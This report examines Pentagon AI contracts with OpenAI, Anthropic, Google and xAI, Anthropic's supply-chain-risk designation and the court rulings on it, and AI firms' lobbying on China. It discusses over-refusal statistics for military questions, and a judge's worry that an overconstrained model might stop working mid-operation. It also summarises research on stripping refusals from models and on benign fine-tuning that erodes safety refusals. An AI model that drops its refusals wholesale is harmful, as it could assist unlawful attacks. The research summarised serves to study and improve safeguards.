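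The companies and officials described something more modest. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO, 2025) announced a "commercial-first approach" in which the companies would help it set up AI agents, models that carry out a series of steps on their own. Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) compares these agents to virtual personal assistants that take over mundane tasks. Anthropic planned prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data", meaning existing models with some extra training on defence material. Writing for Google, Kelly (2025) explained in *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* that the company offered its AI chips and cloud computing as well as its software.

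The Pentagon did not name the missions it had in mind. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, lists intelligence analysis, campaigning, logistics and data collection as areas where the Pentagon had previously said it wanted AI. Albon notes that xAI's chatbot Grok had recently made antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler" after an update. xAI's award was probably well advanced by then, but the Pentagon did not hold it back.

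Much more detail emerged in September 2026, after The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained over 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted. In *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses ranged from logistics to "warfighting". All four agreements also provide for the company and the military to exchange data.

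Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told Biddle that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the department on systems for "surveillance, targeting, and killing". The papers show much closer cooperation than an ordinary software sale involves. But the requests Biddle quotes are for tools that help the military do its existing work, and none is for ability beyond the human level.

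### From prototypes to classified networks

Some of the companies were already doing classified work when they signed. Claude was running on classified networks through Palantir's software, and Google had permission to host secret and top secret data. OpenAI later said it had held back from classified work because its safeguards were not ready.

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to put its models on classified networks too. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) rules out three uses: mass surveillance of Americans, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The models run only in the cloud, where OpenAI can operate its own filters, and not on drones or other equipment in the field. A few days later, the company added that intelligence agencies within the Pentagon, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement.

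The contract language that OpenAI published is looser than that list. It lets the military use the models for "all lawful purposes", and bars them from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to those rules as they stood when it signed, so the Pentagon could not loosen the restriction by rewriting its own policy. Even so, OpenAI's position had changed considerably in eight months. In June 2025, one of its officials told Breaking Defense that all military uses must follow company policies, which prohibited developing or using weapons.

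According to Biddle, an amendment dated 27 February allows OpenAI's engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including the regional commands that run American wars. The government blacked out the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section, so outsiders cannot check how much control OpenAI kept. The papers released for Google and xAI have no such section. But the government had not yet released those companies' contracts for classified networks, so the missing section may not mean that they accepted less oversight.

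Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* reports that the Pentagon soon made a deal with xAI to use Grok on classified systems. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and the start-up Reflection, according to DW. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals* adds Oracle to the list. The Pentagon left out Anthropic because of their dispute over limits on military use. Several of the eight companies mainly sell chips or cloud computing, so the agreements fit a plan to use AI widely more than a plan to invent a new kind.

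Unclassified use grew more slowly. ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil only on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The Pentagon took nearly nine months to add them, though both chatbots were available to the public throughout that time. The military version of ChatGPT is meant for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration, and one suggested use is filling in travel forms.

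### The disputed refusal clause

The Intercept obtained documents including an expanded version of OpenAI's contract, labelled P00003, that called for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that rarely declines users' requests. OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny agreeing to this. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026), OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the document was an earlier draft that the department had proposed. "We rejected that language," Evans said, adding that the department had agreed to remove it.

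Several facts cast doubt on this account. The Intercept asked only for final contracts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003 that day. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed one. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. A Pentagon aide, Trevor Tiedeman, blamed possible "stray voltage or wires crossing" in the release of the records.

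The signed document does not settle the matter, because successive drafts may have carried the same label. Publishing the final contract with the relevant page unredacted would settle it. But OpenAI itself says the Pentagon asked for the clause, which makes it one of the clearest public requests by a military for a change in how a frontier model behaves. The change would make the model more obedient without making it more intelligent.

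#### Why a military might want fewer refusals

Soldiers have to ask about subjects that companies train their models to avoid. A medic may need to know what a nerve agent does to the body, and an analyst may need a summary of a terrorist group's methods. Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on many harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) explains that this training can also make the model refuse harmless requests that it represents similarly. In the paper's experiments, models refused more than 20 percent of requests that only sounded harmful after safety training.

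Researchers disagree about how often refusals would be a problem for soldiers. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) used questions written by veterans of the US Army and special forces to test 31 public models and 3 military ones. The highest rate of outright refusal was 98.2 percent. In *ARMOR 2025* (2026), which tests models on the legal and ethical rules of war, the highest rate was 1.7 percent. The few refusals in that test tended to be on high-stakes questions, such as when troops may attack or how they must treat detainees.

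The two tests' results probably differ so much because models refuse questions about violence and weapons far more often than questions about rules. A contract requirement for "minimal refusal rates" would therefore mean little unless the contract also specified the questions.

OpenAI's competitors have faced the same demand. In *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), Anthropic announced versions of Claude, based on feedback from government users, that "refuse less when engaging with classified information". It said these versions went through the same safety testing as its other models. OpenAI has accused unnamed competitors of reducing or removing guardrails in national security work, though it did so while defending its own deal.

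#### What this could do to safeguards

A developer can reduce mistaken refusals without making a model dangerous. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) describes removing explicit statements of refusal from the answers used in safety training. Models trained this way refused fewer harmless requests, with no consistent loss of safety on four sets of prompts that included attempts to trick them.

Suppressing refusals across the board is a cruder approach. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals* applied it to an open OpenAI model that had already received military training. The share of questions the model answered rose by 66.5 percentage points, and its performance on other military tasks fell by only 2 percent on average. A soldier would find such a model far more useful. But a model that has lost its general tendency to refuse may answer the medic's question about nerve agents and also help someone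 plan an unlawful attack.

Safeguards can also weaken by accident when a developer adapts a model to a customer's needs. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports on seven chat models that researchers trained further on harmless material. In all 21 trials with Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions and answers, the models became more willing to comply with harmful requests, by a median of 22 percentage points. Training on narrower tasks, such as school mathematics, mostly made little difference. Extra training on defence data, of the kind Anthropic planned, might therefore weaken a model's refusals unintentionally. The company would have to retest the adapted model and repair it if necessary.

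Someone also has to decide which refusals are mistakes. A soldier who asks for help with a lawful strike may regard any refusal as a malfunction, even if the company intended it. If the Pentagon alone decided, it could remove a restriction on use by calling it a defect.

### How much the contracts are worth

The $200 million ceiling is the most that the Pentagon can pay each company under its agreement. Anthropic described its agreement as lasting two years, and OpenAI's now runs for two years as well. Spread over that time, the ceiling comes to at most $100 million a year:

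| Company | Annual revenue | $100 million as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | About $400 billion in 2025 | 0.025% |
| Anthropic | At least $18 billion expected for 2026 | 0.6% |
| OpenAI | $10 billion a year as of June 2025 | 1% |
| xAI | About $0.5 billion expected for 2025 | 20% |

The figure for Anthropic is a February estimate from Fortune (2026), which judged that losing the contract was "not a huge blow". Breaking Defense calculated OpenAI's 2 percent by comparing the whole $200 million with a single year's revenue. OpenAI's revenue had roughly doubled by the end of 2025, so the share is probably smaller now. The ceiling would have been a large part of sales only for xAI, but xAI was reportedly spending about $1 billion a month in mid-2025, so $100 million would have covered about three days of spending. xAI has since become part of SpaceX.

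The contracts are even smaller compared with what the companies spend on computing. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, or roughly $19 million a day. A full year's payment at the contract ceiling would have covered about five days of that spending. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft alone, 150 times the entire ceiling. Alphabet's capital spending in 2025, mostly on servers and data centres, was about $91 billion.

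The Pentagon has also committed far less than the ceiling. When it signed, it set aside $1,999,998 for each company, about 1 percent of the maximum. HigherGov, a commercial database of government contracts, shows that by 31 March 2026 the total for OpenAI had risen by one dollar. In mid-2025, OpenAI was earning $2 million in less than two hours. On the day of the July awards, the Air Force signed two contracts worth up to $419 million and $464 million for running and maintaining a single base in Oklahoma.

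These records do not cover all the companies' income from the military. The Pentagon can pay for classified work through other contracts, and it also buys access to models through firms such as Palantir. Total military income could be many times larger than the 2025 agreements suggest, but it would have to be very large to pay for a new frontier model.

### What a contract can bring besides money

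There is good evidence that companies value official standing. OpenAI used its award to launch OpenAI for Government, which brought together its work for customers such as NASA, the Treasury and the Air Force Research Laboratory. Breaking Defense took this as a sign that OpenAI expected more contracts. A month after winning its own award, Anthropic agreed to offer Claude to all three branches of government for $1, according to the federal purchasing agency (GSA, 2025). At that price Anthropic was not seeking immediate revenue, though it may well hope that officials who get used to Claude will pay for it later.

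Standing with the Pentagon also gives companies a say in how the military uses AI. The Pentagon told OpenAI it would set up a working group with leaders of frontier AI companies and cloud providers. OpenAI offers officials "insight into what’s coming next" so they can plan around its future models. This could eventually shape military demand, since officials are more likely to ask for a capability if a supplier has told them it is coming soon.

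There is also strong evidence that the companies have access to secret work, but it is less clear what they gain from it. They exchange data with the military, and their engineers can see how its staff use the models. This should help the companies sell more to defence and intelligence agencies. It probably helps their general research much less, because they could hardly put classified material into a model they sell to the public.

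The case that the contracts brought the companies favourable policy is much weaker. Nine days after the July awards, President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centres. A company could benefit from that order without a defence contract, and the administration had economic reasons for issuing it. Similarly, AI companies wanted a supply of chips and lighter regulation before 2025, and the government's reasons for helping them go well beyond defence. A contract also does not guarantee political protection. Within eight months of Anthropic's award, the Pentagon had moved to bar the company from all defence work.

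Anthropic's exclusion may have given the other companies their strongest reason to cooperate. Fortune considered the lost contract much less important than the risk that other customers would have to stop using Claude. A company that sells to thousands of businesses, some of them defence contractors, could lose far more from a dispute with the Pentagon than it could earn from a $200 million agreement. OpenAI signed its classified deal as Anthropic's dispute reached its peak. It said it wanted to calm relations between the Pentagon and the industry, and had asked for all AI companies to be offered the same terms. Both may be true, but the deal also gave OpenAI a place on classified networks while Anthropic was losing its own.

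This kind of competition is mostly about which restrictions a company will accept or give up. It could weaken safeguards without speeding up development of the next frontier model. The Pentagon's 30-day deadline for installing new models does reward speed, but each company still decides when to release them. The Pentagon has also signed up eight suppliers, which makes it easier to replace one that objects to how the Pentagon uses its models.

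## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic is the supplier that the Pentagon replaced. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, but in February 2026 the company refused to drop two restrictions on how the military could use them. Hegseth then tried to bar it from all defence business. The dispute is unusually good evidence of what the Pentagon wants from AI companies, because the two sides' emails and the account of their last meeting became court records.

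### The two limits

Anthropic had already loosened its rules for military customers. By January 2026 they could use Claude for offensive cyber operations, for analysing foreign intelligence and for some kinds of intelligence collection, according to a ruling by the federal court in San Francisco (Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Anthropic still banned the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for "lethal autonomous warfare", in which Claude might identify a target, decide that the conditions for an attack were met and launch a weapon without a person's approval.

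Both bans were contract terms. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the bans. The Pentagon had accepted them for some time. While they were in force, it granted Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it the $200 million agreement of July 2025.

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept these two restrictions. From 4 December, Dario Amodei and Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language.

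Amodei supported the ban on autonomous weapons because he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for them, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that legislators had not foreseen what AI could do when they wrote existing law, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Better models could eventually resolve his concern about weapons, but they would probably make his concern about surveillance more serious.

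On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court said the company had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the operation. Michael later cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. He wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Hegseth issued his memorandum requiring "any lawful use" terms six days after the Maduro operation.

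### The ultimatum and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses".

If Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on Claude, the Pentagon threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk, which would bar its products from defence work. Alternatively, the Pentagon might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence. The two threats are hard to reconcile because they treat Claude as both too risky to use and too important to do without.

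Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the military makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. A little over an hour before the deadline the next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth also barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. He made the formal designation on 3 March, and three days later his chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The Pentagon still relied on Anthropic when the war with Iran began, the day after Trump's order.

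OpenAI made its deal for classified networks on the day of the deadline, and xAI and others followed. OpenAI's published limits look similar to Anthropic's two, but its contract allows "all lawful purposes". Anthropic wanted the right to forbid a use even if it was legal, and OpenAI mostly gave up that right.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws. Congress gave the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, sole authority to review decisions under one of them, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. Anthropic (2026) explained this difference in its appeal brief.

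| | Defence procurement law (section 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
| Early ruling | 26 March: suspended the designation | 8 April: refused to suspend it |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by 2 to 1 |

#### The San Francisco ruling

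Judge Rita Lin found the government's case weak. Its entire justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael, written after two of the three actions that Anthropic was challenging. The memorandum relied mainly on the idea that Anthropic kept hidden access to Claude once it was running on military systems. The government's lawyers later backed away from this idea and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings outsiders cannot inspect.

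The government's remaining argument was that it had lost "trust" in Anthropic, partly because of the company's statements to the press. Lin ruled that punishing Anthropic for those statements violated its First Amendment right to free speech. She also found that Hegseth had denied Anthropic a fair hearing and exceeded his powers under the procurement law.

The government's own behaviour weakened its case. Just after the ban, an official wrote "we are very close here" about a contract with Anthropic, and by August the government was discussing using the company's Mythos model for sensitive work. Judge Lin thought nobody would do this with a suspected saboteur. She blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

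#### The majority in Washington

The 2018 law defines supply-chain risk more broadly, to include the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product to deny or disrupt its use. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), D.C. Circuit Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic met this definition.

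Katsas relied on the ordinary meanings of "manipulate", which can simply mean to control skilfully, and "deny", which can mean to decline to allow. On this reading, Anthropic meets the definition by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. The definition, he wrote, "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic answered that it had no remote switch to turn Claude off. Katsas replied that each new version brings new training, and that the Pentagon cannot avoid that training by using models "trapped in amber".

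As evidence, he said that Claude's restrictions had more than once prevented government users from completing a task, and that the dispute over the operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. He found it "deeply sobering" that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an operation to fail. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes his conclusion that the President and the Secretary of War must decide how to balance such risks.

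Katsas rejected the free speech claim because Hegseth acted only after Anthropic refused the contract term. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract in 2025 and wanted to expand the relationship. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces this part of the opinion, in which Katsas gives Hegseth's remarks about "sanctimonious rhetoric" little weight in judging whether his decision was lawful. Lin had reached the opposite conclusion from much the same record.

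The evidence about refusals is weaker than it first appears. The incident that government lawyers cited repeatedly before Lin took place in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, not the one for national security customers, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Katsas's reading of the law also covers every other major AI company, because they all train their models to refuse some requests.

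#### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the majority had taken "manipulate" out of context. The word comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she read it as similarly hostile. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes her view that Congress was concerned with "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". CCIA, a technology trade association, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

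Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and put them in a contract. Henderson thought the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of terms the government disliked. She warned that under the majority's reading, any company willing to enforce such terms would be treated as a certain manipulator rather than a possible one. According to Bot Mutiny, she added that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation. She did not decide the free speech question because she thought the law gave Hegseth no power to act.

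#### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's records describe the threats it had in mind. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argues that the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The case was still open in November, and the designation under the 2018 law remained in force.

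The two main rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested. Katsas said he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower definition in the procurement law. But the rulings differ on why Hegseth acted, and a higher court may have to settle that.

### Who should decide what a military may do?

The Pentagon's case rests on accountability. Congress and the courts set limits on the armed forces, and voters can remove the politicians who command them, but nobody elected Amodei. There is also the practical problem that a commander who has planned an operation around Claude cannot wait while a company's lawyers work out whether the operation counts as autonomous warfare. A force using eight suppliers could face eight sets of rules. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief on the Pentagon's side, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and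 decline its business. He objects to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses, because this creates uncertainty.

Anthropic argues that a manufacturer may refuse to supply a product for a use it considers unsafe or wrong. It knows better than its customers how its models fail. The Pentagon could also still buy elsewhere, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. This argument is stronger for weapons than for surveillance. When Anthropic objects that surveillance law has fallen behind, it is asking the military to follow a company's judgment on a question that Congress could decide.

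The Pentagon's argument gives it a good reason to stop buying Claude, which nobody in the lawsuits disputed. Stopping contractors from using Claude too requires further justification. Katsas provided it by accepting that contractors' use of Claude could put military systems at risk, and that Hegseth could make "a clean break" without examining each use. This is reasonable for software that ends up in a weapon, but much less convincing for a contractor's payroll department, which Hegseth's original order would also have covered.

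### Moving to other models

Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90 percent of the military's classified work had moved off Anthropic's models. Maven and Palantir's other work had switched months earlier, and he expected the move to be finished by the end of the month. The 180 days allowed in March had run out about a week before he spoke.

Michael claimed that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He gave no test results, and he is hardly a neutral judge of Anthropic's replacements, since he had negotiated with Amodei and written the memorandum against the company.

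Two officials who spoke anonymously were using the unclassified GenAI.mil website, where Claude had never been available. One won't look at any of the team's work until its author has run it through AI at least once. The other pays for Claude at home and can finish in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. That official mostly blamed the systems, which at the time did not let users build agents or connect the AI to their email. The comparison therefore shows how far military computing lags behind what the public can buy, but it is weak evidence that Claude is better than ChatGPT.

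Michael reasonably concluded that the Pentagon had made a mistake by depending on a single company's model, whatever the merits of the dispute, because the lead in AI changes from month to month.

The switch also suggests that the Pentagon does not value AI capability above everything else. Over a contract term, it went to considerable trouble during a war to replace a model whose abilities its own secretary had praised. If capability had been its top priority, it would probably have accepted two restrictions that Anthropic could not even monitor. Still, the government never gave up Anthropic's technology completely. The NSA's reported use of Mythos suggests that the ban was not strictly enforced when a model could do something the agency badly wanted.

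### What Anthropic lost and gained

The Pentagon could have paid Anthropic at most $100 million a year under the agreement, a very small part of the company's income. The losses from other customers could be much larger. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a history of the case. By September it said the designation had already cost it billions and damaged its reputation before a planned initial public offering.

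Anthropic had reason to present its losses as large, and it has published no breakdown. But the designation could plausibly drive customers away. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that after the September ruling, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Contractors may find that simpler than proving that none of their defence work involves Claude. The judges differed on how serious the harm was. In April the D.C. Circuit called it a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", while Lin, who was considering a much wider ban, found that the full set of measures threatened to cripple the company.

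The gains are harder to measure. Anthropic won support from people who do not usually take sides in procurement disputes, including 149 former judges, former heads of the armed services and retired senior officers. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting it in their personal capacities. Anthropic competes to hire such people, so its stand may have helped it recruit, though no public data shows this. Some customers may also trust a company more for refusing the Pentagon, but Anthropic would have had little reason to tell the courts about any business it won that way.

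### The effect on its competitors

The government had leverage over Anthropic because it has power over thousands of contractors, which buy AI from the same few companies. Military demand can therefore influence AI companies much more than the Pentagon's small AI contracts suggest.

The Pentagon used its influence to get broader permission, which OpenAI granted. It is still unclear how far xAI, Google and the others went. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic warns that American companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The designation can deter a company even if it is unsure the designation would survive an appeal, since Anthropic has already spent most of a year in court.

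There is no comparable evidence that anyone built a more powerful model faster because of the dispute. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview five weeks after the designation, too soon for the dispute to have influenced its development much. Nobody has linked OpenAI's similar progress soon afterwards to its new agreement. Michael's plan to switch between suppliers gives them a reason to keep up with the best models, but their commercial customers already give them the same reason.

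The evidence is mixed on whether the dispute has made AI companies less careful about safety. No company is known to have shortened its safety tests to take Anthropic's place. But Katsas counted both the terms of Anthropic's contract and the refusals it trains into Claude as part of the risk. A company that wants to keep its defence business now has a legal reason to train models that refuse less. In February, the Pentagon had already proposed that OpenAI supply a model with "minimal refusal rates".

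## How AI companies cite rivalry with China when they lobby

In March 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each sent the White House a list of policies they wanted, after President Trump's science office invited comments on the AI Action Plan, a national strategy he had ordered. Trump's order made it national policy to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI, and OpenAI and Google both quoted those words on the first page of their submissions. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Samm Sacks of the think tank New America on the incentive to cite China: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

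### The requests to the White House

Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, signed the company's submission. Anthropic (2025) had sent one a week earlier, and Google described what it wanted in *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025). Meta gave its submission to the newsletter Platformer, which quoted it in *America crafts an AI action plan*.

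| Company | Main requests | Where China came in |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Freedom to train on copyrighted work; relief from state AI laws; faster power projects; a continued ban on advanced chips for China; money for custom security models | In every proposal |
| Anthropic | Tighter chip controls; government testing of models; better security at AI laboratories; 50 gigawatts of new power | As a rival to slow down and a likely thief |
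| Google | Freedom to train on copyrighted work; relief from state AI laws; more power; lighter export rules | Only on patents |
| Meta | No export controls on open models; an executive order on copyright | As a competing supplier of open models |

OpenAI made its boldest claim about copyright when it asked the government to defend training as "fair use", the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Lehane wrote that if Chinese developers could use any data and American companies lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". China probably won't make its developers respect American copyrights, so his premise is plausible. But American companies could still get the data by buying licences, as more than 400 Hollywood figures urged. Platformer, whose writer disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, called the claim "absurd". Licensing millions of small works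 might be impractical, but Congress could solve that by setting a standard fee.

Google asked for much the same freedom without mentioning China. It argued that copyright exceptions help science and spare developers long negotiations. Companies evidently want this rule regardless of Chinese competition.

OpenAI counted 781 state AI bills introduced that year and proposed exempting companies that voluntarily cooperate with a federal office from state rules on the security of frontier models. Lehane argued that states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. This is true, especially for Chinese models that anyone can download, but it supports a single compulsory national law at least as well as a voluntary scheme. Google also wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models, and said developers should not be liable when customers misuse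 their products. Its reason for the liability proposal, that developers often cannot see what customers do, has nothing to do with national security.

The requests for electricity follow most directly from the security argument. Anthropic expected that training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts by 2027. It warned that without enough power at home, American developers might build in authoritarian countries, where models would be easier to steal. OpenAI wanted faster permits, tax credits and loans. It also wanted the government to use the Defense Production Act to give data centres priority for turbines and transformers. If America's lead depends on computing, it needs the electricity. But most of these data centres would serve ordinary customers, so national security alone does not justify making taxpayers share the financial risk.

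Anthropic's request for government testing is harder to explain by self-interest. It had found that DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner was obviously malicious. Anthropic did not consider R1 itself dangerous, but wanted officials to be able to check later models, including its own. It wrote that if evidence showed critical risks, the law should require developers to test for them. Such a law would burden Anthropic too, though perhaps less than a smaller competitor.

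#### Asking for a military customer

OpenAI also asked the government to pay for models that companies would not otherwise build. Lehane proposed custom models trained on classified data for tasks with "no commercial market", such as analysing satellite images or classified nuclear work. He wanted the government to fund the computing immediately. He also supported government promises to buy computing in advance, which would assure investors of demand, and recommended "other transaction" agreements, the kind of contract that the Pentagon gave OpenAI three months later.

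The Pentagon already used such contracts, so OpenAI's letter may not have influenced the award. But the letter shows a supplier trying to create military demand, as Rendall and colleagues suspect the industry does. OpenAI proposed specialised versions of its models and did not ask the military to pay for superintelligence.

OpenAI had apparently tried this before. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

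#### What they got

The White House's July 2025 Action Plan gave the companies much of this. According to Transformer, it called for fewer regulatory barriers, discouraged state AI laws, and promised faster construction and more government purchases of AI, especially by the Pentagon. It also backed open models. Anthropic said in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the recommendations reflected its own, but that it still wanted strict export controls. Instead, the administration let Nvidia resume selling China its H20 chip, which Anthropic had specifically asked the government to control. The decision angered many national security experts, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025).

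### Staying ahead by selling chips, or by not selling them

Anthropic and Nvidia both say that America must win in AI, but Anthropic concludes that American companies should not sell advanced chips to China, while Nvidia concludes that they should. Each company's position matches its business interests. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and sells no chips, while Nvidia loses sales with every export control.

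Anthropic argues that frontier models need large numbers of advanced chips, so a country that cannot get them will fall behind. Nvidia's H20 is worse than its H100 for a model's initial training but very good at generating text. That speed also helps developers build better models, because they now improve models partly by having them generate many answers and rewarding the best. Anthropic also wanted to close smaller gaps in export controls. Buyers in many countries could order almost 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without review, and some of those chips might end up in China.

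Nvidia has called export controls "misguided" and says America "wins" by "sharing our technologies with the world". David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, expanded on this argument, defining victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". He thought it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to make its own.

Anthropic measures America's lead by the gap between the best American and Chinese models, while Sacks measures it by market share. Which matters more depends partly on how soon AGI arrives. If it is only a few years away, controls could hold China back during the decisive period, and a Chinese chip industry that matured a decade later would come too late to matter. If AGI is far off, the controls give China a motive and enough time to replace Nvidia. In March 2025 Anthropic expected AI as capable as Nobel Prize winners by late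 2026 or 2027. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, dismissed the notion of imminent AGI as "effectively proven wrong", but progress in 2026 has made that position difficult to defend.

Both supporters and opponents of export controls can cite DeepSeek. Its success seemed to show that the controls had failed, but Anthropic's Clark (2025) told a House committee that DeepSeek had probably bought its chips before the October 2023 controls covered them. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) traces how Chinese developers built a network of freely shared models and software as American controls tightened. The controls may have pushed them to share, but they might have done so anyway, since both governments were encouraging open-source AI before the controls grew strict.

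Nvidia's argument is weaker still because Beijing has told Chinese laboratories to limit their use of foreign chips, and may build up its own industry however many chips Washington lets it buy. *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* (Rosen, 2026) reports that John Moolenaar, the chairman of a House committee on China, called smuggling "a pervasive threat". Smuggling is a problem for Anthropic's argument because it weakens the controls, but it also suggests that Chinese buyers cannot easily get the chips they want at home.

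#### Meta and Zuckerberg's essay

Meta has cited rivalry with China to oppose one kind of export control and support another. In March 2025 it told the White House that export controls on open models would let companies such as DeepSeek "set the AI standard" for the world. The concern is reasonable, since developers who cannot download an American model can use a Chinese one. But the PLA can also download open American models, and researchers linked to it had already downloaded Meta's Llama. Platformer points out that Meta did not mention this.

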